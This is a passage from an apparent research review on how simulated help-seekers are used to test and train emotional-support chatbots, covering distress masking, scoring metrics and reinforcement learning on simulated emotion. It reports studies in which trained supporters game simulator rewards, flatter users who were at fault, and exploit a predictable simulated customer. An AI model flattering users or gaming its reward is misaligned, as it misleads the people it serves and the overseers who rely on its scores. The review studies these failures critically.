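A simulator with a private inner state can track $d$ and $x$ separately, but this helps only if the rule that updates $d$ distinguishes relief from silence. If the rule lowers $d$ whenever the seeker stops complaining, the hidden score after B will be about 25, repeating the error in the transcript.

This could happen without anyone intending it. SAGE, for example, updates its emotion score from the conversation so far, including the seeker's own messages. If the seeker writes "it's fine, honestly" out of politeness, the next update is based partly on a false clue.

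A simulator can reduce this risk by updating the patient's internal state before choosing what the patient expresses. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), the red-teaming framework that tracks hopelessness, simulates patients with alcohol problems. After each message from the AI therapist, the simulator interprets the message, updates ten psychological values and records why they changed. It then chooses how the patient will manage the emotion, such as by expressive suppression or distraction, and writes the reply. In one example, a patient's hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, but the patient becomes intellectually detached and says only "Easier said than done..."

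The values change before the patient decides what to show, so hiding a feeling does not by itself lower it, but the false clue can still enter at the next turn. The final step is also meant to keep outward behaviour consistent with inner thoughts, which may make the patient's words match the feelings more closely.

The size of each update matters too. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing other people's emotions, has its simulator track anger and trust. A generic acknowledgement of the user's point can change either score by only 1 or 2 points, while a reply that addresses the user's concern can change it by 3 to 5. This is a sensible defence against Supporter B, but ten generic replies could still lower anger by 20 points, as much as four replies that each lower it by 5.

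The two simulators in *RLVER* (2025), which trains supporters on simulated emotion, differ in a similar way. The easier one may react well to general encouragement even if the supporter has ignored what the seeker wanted. The harder one requires the supporter to address the seeker's goals, and it also reveals less about its inner state. Anyone who compares results from the two is therefore changing both how easily the seeker is comforted and how much it reveals.

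### Scores that follow the seeker's words

Some existing measures would reward Supporter B. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, tested a counselling chatbot on simulated clients and used a model that recognises emotion in text to estimate their distress. They measured improvement as

$$\frac{I_{\text{start}} - I_{\min}}{\text{largest drop observed}},$$

where $I_{\min}$ is the lowest distress the client expressed at any point. One calm sentence is enough to earn the full drop. A client who goes from 70 to 25 and back to 70 scores the same as one who stays at 25.

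Six mental health experts reviewed excerpts from the sessions and judged the measure at least moderately appropriate as a practical sign of progress in 61.7% of their ratings, which is lukewarm support. Zhang and colleagues present their results as evidence about controlling a dialogue, not about clinical benefit.

Conversations between real people suggest that scores that reward a fall in expressed distress would favour supporters who reassure and advise over those who ask questions. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American support service. A small language model labelled the emotion in every message, and the researchers compared the texter's messages immediately before and after each volunteer's reply. Expressed distress tended to fall after reassurance, suggestions and information,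 and rose slightly after questions and restatements.

A score based on the next message would therefore push a supporter towards reassurance and away from questions. Gong and colleagues decline to call the questions ineffective, since a question often invites someone to say more about what hurts. But they had only the words, so they could not tell whether the reassurance relieved anyone. The labels can also be wrong. One texter wrote about feeling alone and having to keep it from the children, and the model classed them as hopeful.

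*Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) compares the change in clients' expressed distress with the scores they gave their sessions. It uses 6,589 hour-long counselling sessions in Japanese, which professional counsellors and trainees role-played in text. After each session, the person playing the client scored it out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the distress in the client's messages from 0 to 3, and Inaba calculated the change by subtracting the average for the first half of the session from the average for the second.

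Sessions with higher scores tended to show a larger fall in expressed distress, but the correlation was only −0.27. Among the third of sessions that clients rated lowest, expressed distress rose by 0.14 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.57. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, distress still fell in about 40% of those sessions.

Some of those clients may have sounded better without being helped, as they would if they were suppressing their distress. But the clients were acting, the distress ratings were noisy, and a score for the whole session covers much more than mood.

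Inaba's results also offer some support for Supporter B. In sessions that clients rated highly, counsellors asked fewer questions and used more affirmation, meaning praise for the client's strengths or efforts. Affirmation also correlated with falling distress ($\rho = -0.20$), but these correlations cannot show that praise caused the improvement. Inaba warns that generic praise from a language model could become flattery, and suggests separating it from praise for something the client actually did.

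In ESConv, where seekers rated their own emotion, words and ratings also agree to some extent. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) compared seekers whose ratings fell from the maximum intensity of 5 to 1 or 2 with those whose ratings fell only to 3 or 4. The first group expressed more positive values in their last four turns. These are group averages, so they cannot be used to identify individual seekers who sounded better than they felt.

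Rubrics that rate the supporter's behaviour, like ESC-Judge's, could also name Supporter B's faults. The expert annotators in *MHSafeEval* (2026) treated it as harmful when a counsellor closed off a client's feelings by turning to practical planning. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a counsellor stays warm but drops the subject or turns to small talk to keep the client comfortable.

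Suppression thus goes undetected when the seeker responds by masking his distress, the score is based on what he says, and no one penalizes the supporter for closing the subject. Supporter C is harder to catch with a rubric, because C never deflects a feeling that the seeker has expressed.

### Feeling helped without feeling better

People can also sincerely say that a conversation helped when their distress has not fallen. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, showed 89 people a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told some listeners to be empathic and others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more positive way of looking at the film.

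Two days later, the participants watched the film again and rated how much the earlier conversation had benefited them.

| Listener's response | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Perceived benefit (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Empathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

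People whose listeners reframed the film were less upset both at first and two days later. Empathic listening made people slightly more upset at first and had no detectable effect two days later, yet people with empathic listeners reported more benefit, though that difference was only marginally significant ($p < 0.10$). Nils and Rimé suggest that people felt closer to an empathic listener and less lonely, and mistook this for a fall in distress.

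Other experiments support this. Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, found that people assigned to talk about their emotions recovered no better over the following days or at two months. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* found that messages offering a new way of seeing the problem reduced distress, while emotional support had about the same effect as saying nothing. Participants still felt slightly closer to the person who sent the emotional support. However, a newer study of friends, *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, found that reframing had only a limited effect on mood. That study was small and its conversations were short, so the advantage of reframing is plausible but uncertain.

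Reframing can look a lot like what Supporter B does. The listeners pointed out that the footage had led to tougher laws and the closure of cattle markets, and that people are also capable of great kindness. These hopeful remarks seem to have worked. The likely difference is that the listeners tied them to what had upset the viewer, whereas B uses hopeful remarks to change the subject. A judge model that penalised every hopeful remark would penalise some that really help.

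None of these experiments scored how distressed people sounded, so they distinguish felt distress from perceived benefit but not from expressed distress. In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) make a similar distinction for chatbots, separating feeling heard from a short-term fall in symptoms, and both from a lasting change in how people experience themselves and others.

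The nearest evidence on chatbots comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 others talk to one once. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a personal relationship with the user and others avoided one. Users found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable, but no more helpful. The four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

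This shows that people can enjoy a chatbot that does them no measurable good. It does not show suppression, because Kirk and colleagues relied on users' self-reports and did not compare them with how distressed the users' messages sounded. The participants also represented the general population, so many may have had little distress to relieve.

No published study seems to have shown a chatbot lowering expressed distress while felt distress stayed the same. Researchers could look for this by collecting private ratings alongside the transcripts, as ESConv did, and collecting them again some days later. There is good reason to think chatbots might suppress the expression of distress without relieving it, but how often this happens, if at all, is unknown.

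### When calming is real help

One objection to this argument is that people who sound calmer usually are calmer. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, 22 participants described difficult feelings before a conversation and positive ones during or after it. One found that just typing everything out helped. People have less reason to be polite in a diary than in a reply to the chatbot.

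Controlled trials also find relief. According to *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, chatbots reduced stress among adolescents and young adults by 0.41 standard deviations across six studies. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single structured chatbot session reduced breakup distress a week later, compared with completing assessments alone. A smaller advantage remained after a month. That chatbot had users bring up a painful belief and then challenged it, which is closer to Supporter A's approach than to B's.

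The evidence for lasting relief is weaker. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

So a fall in expressed distress is evidence of relief, and a test need not ignore it. The model requires only that the fall sometimes comes from masking, and that some supporters cause more masking than others. Masking may also weaken the feeling a little, as some laboratory experiments on expressive suppression found. If the man's felt distress drops from 70 to 65 because he stops talking about it, B deserves 5 points, still far from 45.

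Temporary comfort can also be useful. Nils and Rimé note that people are rarely open to a new perspective just after something upsetting, and suggest that empathy may suit this period better than reframing. Reassurance might be the right response on the night the man's partner leaves, but not three weeks later.

Distraction is harder to classify. If a supporter gets the man talking about football and his felt distress falls to 50 for the evening, that counts as resolution when measured then. Talking about football may even be better for him than another hour on the breakup. Friends who repeatedly go over their problems tend to be close, but they are also more prone to depression. A rubric should therefore not treat every change of subject as suppression, and a simulator should let some distractions lower felt distress, at least for a while.

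For some people, relief sustains the problem. In obsessive–compulsive disorder, a person may repeatedly ask whether the door is locked or whether a thought makes them dangerous. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* explains that an answer ends the distress for the moment, which rewards asking. One person quoted in *Reassurance Robots* (2026) wrote, "I've started using chatgpt for reassurance, and I find myself feeling more anxious." The easily comforted simulator may accurately represent such a person's distress that evening, but it wrongly keeps the distress at 20 the next day. Even a perfect measure of felt distress at the end of the chat would miss the harm, because it appears later.

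Looking for hidden distress can also do harm. *Venting Emotions Can Be Psychological Damaging* (2021), a popular article, cites studies finding that a debriefing technique for trauma survivors may not help and may make them worse. It adds that people who do not talk about a traumatic event may simply be more resilient. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) criticizes chatbots for false reassurance, but also for asking another probing question when someone is trying to end the conversation.

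The balance depends on how many seekers are hiding something. Suppose that probing relieves 25 points of distress in a seeker who is masking and adds 5 points to one who is fine. If a share $q$ of seekers are masking, probing does more good than harm on average when

$$25q > 5(1 - q),$$

or when $q$ is above one sixth. The true costs and benefits are unknown, but a test in which every calm seeker is secretly miserable would reward supporters for interrogating everyone. Some of the simulated seekers who say they are fine should have low felt distress, and the supporter should lose points for refusing to believe them.

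## Training supporters on simulated emotion

A flawed score does more damage in training than in testing. A supporter that merely quiets distress scores too high in a test. When that score is used as a reward in training, the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, so a mistake in the simulated seeker can have a lasting effect on how the supporter behaves.

The main example is *RLVER*, from a team at Tencent. It trains supporters with SAGE, the test in which a simulated seeker keeps a private emotion score.

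### From emotion score to reward

The supporter starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes. It is told that it is chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the seeker in 500 training scenarios.

The conversation runs as in SAGE, with the simulator updating the seeker's emotion score after each reply. When the conversation ends, the reward is the final score $e_T$ divided by 100:

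$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

A training algorithm then makes the replies from well-rewarded conversations more likely. The team tried two. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a second network to predict the reward, strengthens replies that lead to more than the prediction, and limits how far each update can move the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It runs several conversations from the same starting point, four in this case, and compares each reward with the others:

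$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If the four conversations score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the last gets $A = 1.41$, the first gets −1.41 and the middle two get 0. The model becomes more likely to write its replies from the last conversation and less likely to write those from the first. Neither algorithm's updates depend on why the seeker's score rose.

The team trained two versions with each algorithm, one of which had to reason privately before every reply.

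### What the training changed

The Sentient Benchmark consists of 100 new support conversations with SAGE's seekers. The team also built a casual chat test, in which some seekers talk about an interest and others wait for the supporter to keep the conversation going.

| Supporter | Sentient Benchmark | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
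| GRPO | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |

The best version gained 66 points on the Sentient Benchmark, a very large improvement for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of its conversations that ended with the seeker's score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the leaderboard in June 2025 but has since been replaced by stronger models, scored 82.4. Casual chat improved by only 24 points, and 30% of those conversations still failed. General ability hardly declined, with the score on a set of maths problems falling from 77.8 to 76.6.

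A judge model labelled the strategies in each reply. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, with deep empathy increasing about eightfold in the best version. Advice stayed rare, but its average effect on the seeker's score rose from about −4 points to slightly above zero, so the supporter model probably got better at choosing when to give it. The team describe the overall change as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy.

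Their category of deep empathy is rather broad, though. It includes working out what the seeker has left unsaid, agreeing with him by describing how the supporter would react in his place, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. In one of the team's example stories, the supporter remembers crying under the quilt in the final year of school. A language model would have to invent such a memory. A simulated friend has no reason to object to the story, but a person who knows he is talking to a chatbot might.

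In one published example of this praise, the seeker had proposed an idea at a meeting, and his boss cut him off and said that it lacked depth. The trained supporter tells him that he "showed guts" and calls this leadership. In four replies, it never asks what the idea was. The seeker's hidden intention was to receive sincere praise, so these replies were what the simulator rewarded. A good friend might also say these things that evening, but they leave him no better prepared if his boss was right.

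### Is the reward verifiable?

The name stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". Developers usually call a reward verifiable when a program can check the result, for example whether a maths answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests. Here, the team use the word to mean that each change in the emotion score follows from recorded reasoning about the seeker's personality and goals and the conversation so far.

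That record lets a researcher read why the score rose, which is impossible with a reward model that outputs only a number. But there is no correct answer to check the score against, because DeepSeek-V3 decides how the seeker feels. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" for this reason, so "inspectable" would describe the reward better than "verifiable".

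The team also argue that their method resists reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They rely on a wide variety of seekers to prevent this, and they checked whether the supporter was raising its scores simply by writing more. With PPO, the version that reasoned before replying wrote shorter replies than the other version early in training, and its replies grew longer only after its scores were high. This is good evidence that length did not cause the improvement.

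It is not evidence about flattery or suppression, since a flattering or deflecting reply can be short. The team also had a judge model rate five skills, including empathy, insight and the quality of suggestions, and all five improved. But the rubric gives higher scores for warm, precise validation of the seeker's feelings and does not assess whether the supporter was right to agree with the seeker.

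The Sentient Benchmark could not detect either problem, because its simulator has the same design as the one used in training, with the same model playing the seeker and the same eight kinds of hidden intention. If DeepSeek-V3 overvalues a comforting phrase, the supporter learns the phrase in training and then gets credit for it in the test. And because SAGE's seekers can hardly mask their distress, a supporter that training had made more likely to silence real people could still score very well.

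### A simulated customer who became too familiar

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what can happen when training and testing share a simulator. Its agents handle customer service tasks, such as changing an order, by talking to a simulated customer and editing a database. The reward is verifiable in the ordinary sense, since it depends on how closely the database matches the correct final version.

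DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of either 0.1 or 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the customer's phrasing was much more predictable at 0.1. The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner.

The performance of the agent trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer held up throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the test. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's success on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer received less reward in training, but its performance in tests with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

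Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit the customer's predictable phrasing. They infer this from the scores without identifying the phrases, and they compare only one pair of settings. The result is still concerning for emotional support, because the agent overfitted to the simulated customer even though the customer did not contribute to the reward. In *RLVER*, the simulated seeker supplies both the conversation and the reward, so a supporter has more to exploit.

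There is some evidence that the supporter's improvement is not just overfitting. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On *EIBench*, with Qwen3-Max as the simulator instead of DeepSeek-V3, the model's score rose from −22.4 to −9.8. Three people who read the conversations without knowing which model was which rated the trained model 3.0 out of 4 and the untrained one 2.3. However, they saw only transcripts, so they would have missed any masking that left no trace in the words.

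### What seekers who want agreement teach

Flattery is easier to measure than suppression because it shows in the supporter's words. The training set contains a clear incentive to flatter. Of the 500 seekers, 66 privately want the supporter to agree that they did nothing wrong and 57 want praise for something they did, which together is 24.6%. Others want something different, including 66 who want help reflecting on themselves and 66 who want a critical analysis of the problem. The supporter is not told which kind of seeker it is talking to.

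In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50% and trained the same Qwen2.5 model on each mixture. A newer model played the seekers. They then gave the trained supporters 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the poster in half of these posts. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault on the poster's part.

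Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the endorsement rate by about 3 points as measured by one judge model and about 4 as measured by another.

The supporter might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everybody. To separate these possibilities, the team used signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of blameless posters whom the supporter endorses and $F$ the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

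$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

A higher $d'$ means the supporter's endorsements better separate blameless posters from those at fault, and a lower $c$ means the supporter endorses people more readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, so its $d'$ was about 0.69.

As the share of validation-seekers rose from 0 to 50%, the supporter became more willing to endorse both blameless posters and those at fault, but it could tell the two groups apart as well as before. According to the first judge model's ratings, $c$ fell by 0.46 and $d'$ rose slightly. If $d'$ had stayed the same, the fall in $c$ would have raised endorsement rates from 61% to about 77% for blameless posters and from 34% to about 52% for those at fault.

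Asking the supporter for honesty barely reduced the rise in endorsement among posters at fault. In the runs with a share of 24.6% or 50%, endorsement rose on average by 11 points among those who asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

When Zhang and colleagues told the supporter during training what each seeker wanted, it endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed other seekers who were at fault less often than the untrained model had. The general increase in endorsement therefore seems to come from lacking this information, which chatbots normally don't have either.

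The team also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that was given neither the seeker's wishes nor his score. Among posters at fault who asked for honesty, training with 50% validation-seekers still raised endorsement by 13 points compared with training on none, versus 17 points with the emotion score. The rated conversation still included the seeker's replies, which probably revealed how pleased he was. A developer therefore can't remove the seeker's bias just by having a separate model do the scoring.

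Common tests did not detect the change. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the trained models' scores did not vary consistently with the share of validation-seekers. Of six usable published models trained for empathy, five, including versions from *RLVER*, endorsed more posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty than their base models did. The team had predicted the effect for two specific models and found it clearly in only one. The published models differ from their base models in several ways, so the controlled runs are much better evidence about the cause.

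The controlled runs used only single replies to posts about blame, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect on real users. Flattery also differs from suppression, since a man who wants to hear that he was right may really feel better when he hears it. But the same process could plausibly teach a supporter to encourage suppression. If some simulated seekers calm down at any reassurance, and the supporter cannot tell which ones do, it may learn to reassure everyone, including people who respond by going quiet.

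The emotion score does sometimes fall when a supporter agrees with the help-seeker. In a conversation that Wei and colleagues published, an illustrator complains that her partner belittles her work. She secretly wants recognition as an artist and help in reflecting on what she expects from the relationship. A supporter trained with *RLVER*'s method takes her side against him and adds an insult of its own, and her score drops from 40 to 10. The supporter gave this reply even though its training was supposed to discourage such mistakes. This is a single example, chosen to show a rival method to advantage.

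### A stricter and more reserved seeker

The obvious remedy for simulated seekers who are too open and too easily pleased is to train supporters on seekers who are more guarded and harder to please. *RLVER* tried this using PPO. It instructed the simulator never to reveal the seeker's hidden intention, and to give more background detail so that the supporter would still have enough information to respond to. The new seeker also responds less to general encouragement.

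The team gave both seekers the same conversations up to the same reply. The original seeker's emotion score rose after 52.4% of replies and the stricter one's after 33.1%. The team called this percentage strategy acceptance. DeepSeek-R1 then compared each seeker's private thoughts and needs with what he said. Expression of emotion and need was 78.6% for the original seeker and 63.6% for the stricter one.

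Supporters trained on the stricter, more reserved seeker did worse, even when the test used that seeker as well.

| Supporter | Seeker in training | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Original | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| With reasoning | Strict and reserved | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Without reasoning | Original | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Without reasoning | Strict and reserved | 19.8 | 25.9 |

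The team's explanation is that a very demanding seeker gives a weak supporter too little to learn from. This makes sense, since even with the original seeker, only 2% of the untrained model's conversations ended with a perfect score. If nearly every conversation ends near zero, the rewards differ too little for the algorithm to favor the better replies. The version that reasoned first still improved in empathy and insight, but its suggestions got worse, probably because few conversations reached the point where advice was welcome.

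It would be easy to read this experiment as evidence against training on seekers who hide things. But strictness and reserve changed together, so only two of the four possible combinations have results:

| | More open | More reserved |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to please** | 79.2 | Not tried |
| **Stricter** | Not tried | 66.4 |

Let $s$ be the effect of strictness on the score, $h$ the effect of hiding more, and $k$ any extra effect of combining them. The experiment shows only that

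$$s + h + k = 66.4 - 79.2 = -12.8.$$

Strictness might subtract 20 points while concealment adds 7.2, or concealment might cause the whole loss. Filling in the two empty cells would show which explanation is right.

The reserved seeker is also poorly suited to studying masking, because he is instructed not to reveal what he wants from the conversation but may still be frank about how bad he feels. DeepSeek-R1's comparison included one question close to masking, which was whether a positive reply covered a negative private attitude. The published percentage combines this with how fully the seeker expressed his thoughts and needs, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point difference reflects hidden distress.

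### Matching the seeker to the supporter

Wei and colleagues also found that adding difficult seekers can backfire, and found a way to make them useful. They kept the original 500 scenarios but varied how soon the seeker discloses details and deeper needs (three levels), how intensely he expresses negative emotion (two levels), and how much he trusts the supporter (four levels), which makes 24 kinds of seeker.

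Drawing these kinds at random added variety, but the supporter scored 69.4 on SAGE, slightly below the 72.0 it scored when trained with *RLVER*'s method. On *EIBench*, this training lowered its score from the untrained model's −22.4 to −40.6.

Their full method picks kinds of seeker that the supporter can handle about half the time. For each kind, it estimates the share $p$ of conversations that end with an emotion score above a threshold such as 50, and gives priority to kinds with a high value of

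$$B = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

A kind of seeker that the supporter satisfies half the time gets $B = 1$, and one it satisfies 90% of the time gets 0.2. A bonus for rarely tried kinds and some random selection keep the other kinds in training. With the same number of conversations, the supporter reached 79.2 on SAGE and −7.6 on *EIBench*. The human readers' rating rose from 3.0 to 3.5.

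This supports the view that the strict and reserved seeker failed mainly because it was too hard for a beginner. The full method's worst run of three scored 78.1 and the older method's best of three scored 73.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Disclosure and trust vary separately here, so the same set-up could also isolate the effect of concealment. However, none of the 24 kinds of seeker is told to sound better than he feels, so even this training would give the supporter no practice with masking.

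### Copying a stronger supporter

Difficult seekers seem to do less harm when the supporter learns from examples instead of rewards. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 support their average-case and worst-case seekers, collected 1,000 conversations with each, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to imitate GPT-5.4's replies. The examples already contained good answers to hostile seekers, so the small model did not have to find them by trial and error.

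The table shows some of its ratings, out of 5, in new conversations with worst-case seekers.

| Training conversations | Mood improvement | Engagement | Adapting strategy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 3.50 |
| Average-case | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Worst-case | 1.26 | 1.52 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Mixture | 1.42 | 1.68 | 2.62 | 4.00 |

The mixture was best or tied for best on 13 of the 14 qualities. If it contained all 2,000 conversations, it had twice as much data as either of the other two sets, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. Testing a mixture of the same size as the other sets would show whether variety itself helps.

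The student's mood improvement score stayed very low, but GPT-5.4 itself scored only 1.52, and any supporter has little room to do better when the simulator forces the seeker's mood down. The student came surprisingly close to its teacher. Its larger gains were in adapting strategy, where training on worst-case conversations helped more than training on average-case ones.

The seekers that Yang and colleagues built never mask their distress, so the student, which learned by imitating these conversations, could not learn from them how to respond to someone who says he is fine when he isn't.

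### Other rewards, and real people

Other developers reward something other than the seeker's final feelings. *Kardia-R1* (2025) rates the supporter at each turn against a written rubric. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds together the outputs of two trained reward models, one for empathy and one for sounding human. Neither reward depends on a simulated feeling being accurate, but both can favour replies that merely sound caring. When Zhang and colleagues tested *Kardia-R1*, it endorsed 64% of the posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, compared with 30% for its base model. They did not isolate the cause of the increase, which may not be the rubric.

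A fixed rubric also applies the same standard of good support throughout a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* argues against this because a seeker may need reassurance at first, understanding later and practical guidance at the end.

*EIBench* keeps the simulated feelings but also rewards each reply that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. This helps the algorithm identify which replies affected the outcome of a long conversation. Like other scores based on the next message, though, these rewards may discourage questions about something painful.

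Wei and colleagues collected their human ratings from people who read conversations with simulated seekers, so the ratings do not show whether the training helps anyone in distress. A better test would randomly assign people with a real problem to talk to the model from either before or after training, and collect private ratings of their distress. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked the relationship-seeking chatbots more but found them no more helpful. A supporter trained to make a simulated friend enjoy the conversation could well produce the same result.

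## Simulated seekers that open up only as trust grows

None of the seekers in these training experiments had instructions to hide how bad they felt. The most common way to give a simulated seeker something to hide is to store the whole problem in the simulator and add a gate, which is a rule that determines how much of the problem the seeker can talk about at each turn.

In the fullest version, each hidden item $j$ has a threshold $\theta_j$, and the simulator keeps a trust level $T_t$ that moves with the supporter's messages. At turn $t$ the seeker can draw on

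$$R_t = \{\, j : j \text{ bears on the topic and } T_t \ge \theta_j \,\}.$$

The man whose partner moved out might talk about the lease at any level of trust, about his sleep once he has a little trust, and about crying in the car only once he has a lot.

### Asking the simulator to hold back

The simplest way to control how much a simulated seeker reveals is a sentence in the prompt. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether supporters help more when they can look things up, such as the weather or nearby parks. For the seeker's first message, the simulator is told to hint at the problem but "leave key details unstated". From the second message on, this instruction is gone, and the simulator is told only that the seeker may hesitate, argue or change the subject. The prompt contains the full description of the seeker's situation throughout.

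The simulator keeps no record of how much the seeker trusts the supporter, so he could tell the whole story in his second message, before the supporter has done anything to earn it. One outside check does change his behaviour. If another model finds that the supporter has made up a fact, such as a café that doesn't exist, the next prompt tells the seeker to doubt it, but doubting a fact is different from distrusting the person who stated it. The judge model is also instructed to treat the seeker's reactions as its main evidence, so the supporter's score rises when the seeker politely accepts a suggestion.

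Two experiments suggest that prompts alone only weakly control how open simulated clients are. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Share Your Story?*, had GPT-4o-mini play therapy clients and rate their openness and self-awareness from 1 to 5. Clients told to be realistic averaged 5.0 for openness. Clients told to be closed and unaware of their own thoughts still averaged 4.28 for openness and 4.15 for self-awareness.

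In the other experiment, *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) told a simulated patient to start guarded and open up gradually as trust built. The patient still disclosed sensitive material in 42% of turns, against 15% for a patient with a gate. This comparison is rough because it replayed messages that trainees had written to a different version of the patient. Both experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, but Heo and colleagues' low self-disclosure scores show that larger models had trouble with such instructions too.

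### Keeping part of the profile out of the prompt

Kim and colleagues therefore built MindVoyager, which keeps hidden material away from the model that writes the client's words. They first had three counselling experts read 20 sessions with an ordinary simulated client and list what seemed unlike real clients. Excessive self-awareness made up 36% of the experts' comments, and excessive willingness to share experiences made up 26%.

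MindVoyager stores each client as an expert-written diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy. The outer part contains situations, thoughts, emotions and behaviour. The inner part contains core beliefs, the rules that follow from them, coping strategies and the history behind them all. At the start, the model receives $N$ outer elements and no inner ones.

A second model, the cognition mediator, checks the conversation at intervals. If it judges that the supporter has established rapport, one more outer element becomes available:

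$$N \leftarrow N + 1.$$

The mediator separately checks whether the supporter has helped the client explore himself. If so, the inner part opens, all at once according to the published formula. In the easy setting, the client starts with three outer elements and the mediator makes this check every turn. In the hard setting, he starts with one and the mediator checks every third turn.

The two checks roughly match the difference between a client who won't say something and one who can't yet see it. The simulator implements both by leaving text out of the prompt. This works quite well for self-opacity but less well for secrets, because a person with a secret knows what he is avoiding. A model that hasn't been given the secret can't deliberately avoid it, and if the supporter asks directly, it may invent an answer that contradicts the profile. $N$ also never falls, so a clumsy supporter can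 delay progress but not reverse it.

Kim and colleagues scored supporters in two ways. The first score is the share of sessions in which the mediator uncovered the entire diagram. For the second, a language model tries to reconstruct the inner elements from the conversation, and the score is the share that match the originals in meaning.

| Supporter | Diagram uncovered, easy (%) | Diagram uncovered, hard (%) | Inner elements recovered, hard (%) |
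|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 98 | 21 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 98 | 94 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92 | 61 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 57 | 16 |
| Camel, trained for counselling | 78 | 55 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 17 |

The gate makes the test harder and reveals differences between supporters that would look alike with an open client. But the values in the last column are low for all of them. With Llama-3.1-70B, the whole diagram was available to the client in 98% of hard sessions, yet a reader could recover only about a fifth of what mattered. Opening a gate lets the client mention something but doesn't make him do so. Kim and colleagues conclude that getting a client to elaborate is the harder skill. The mediator may also open the gate too readily, or too late for the client to use the information it releases.

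### A score that only rises

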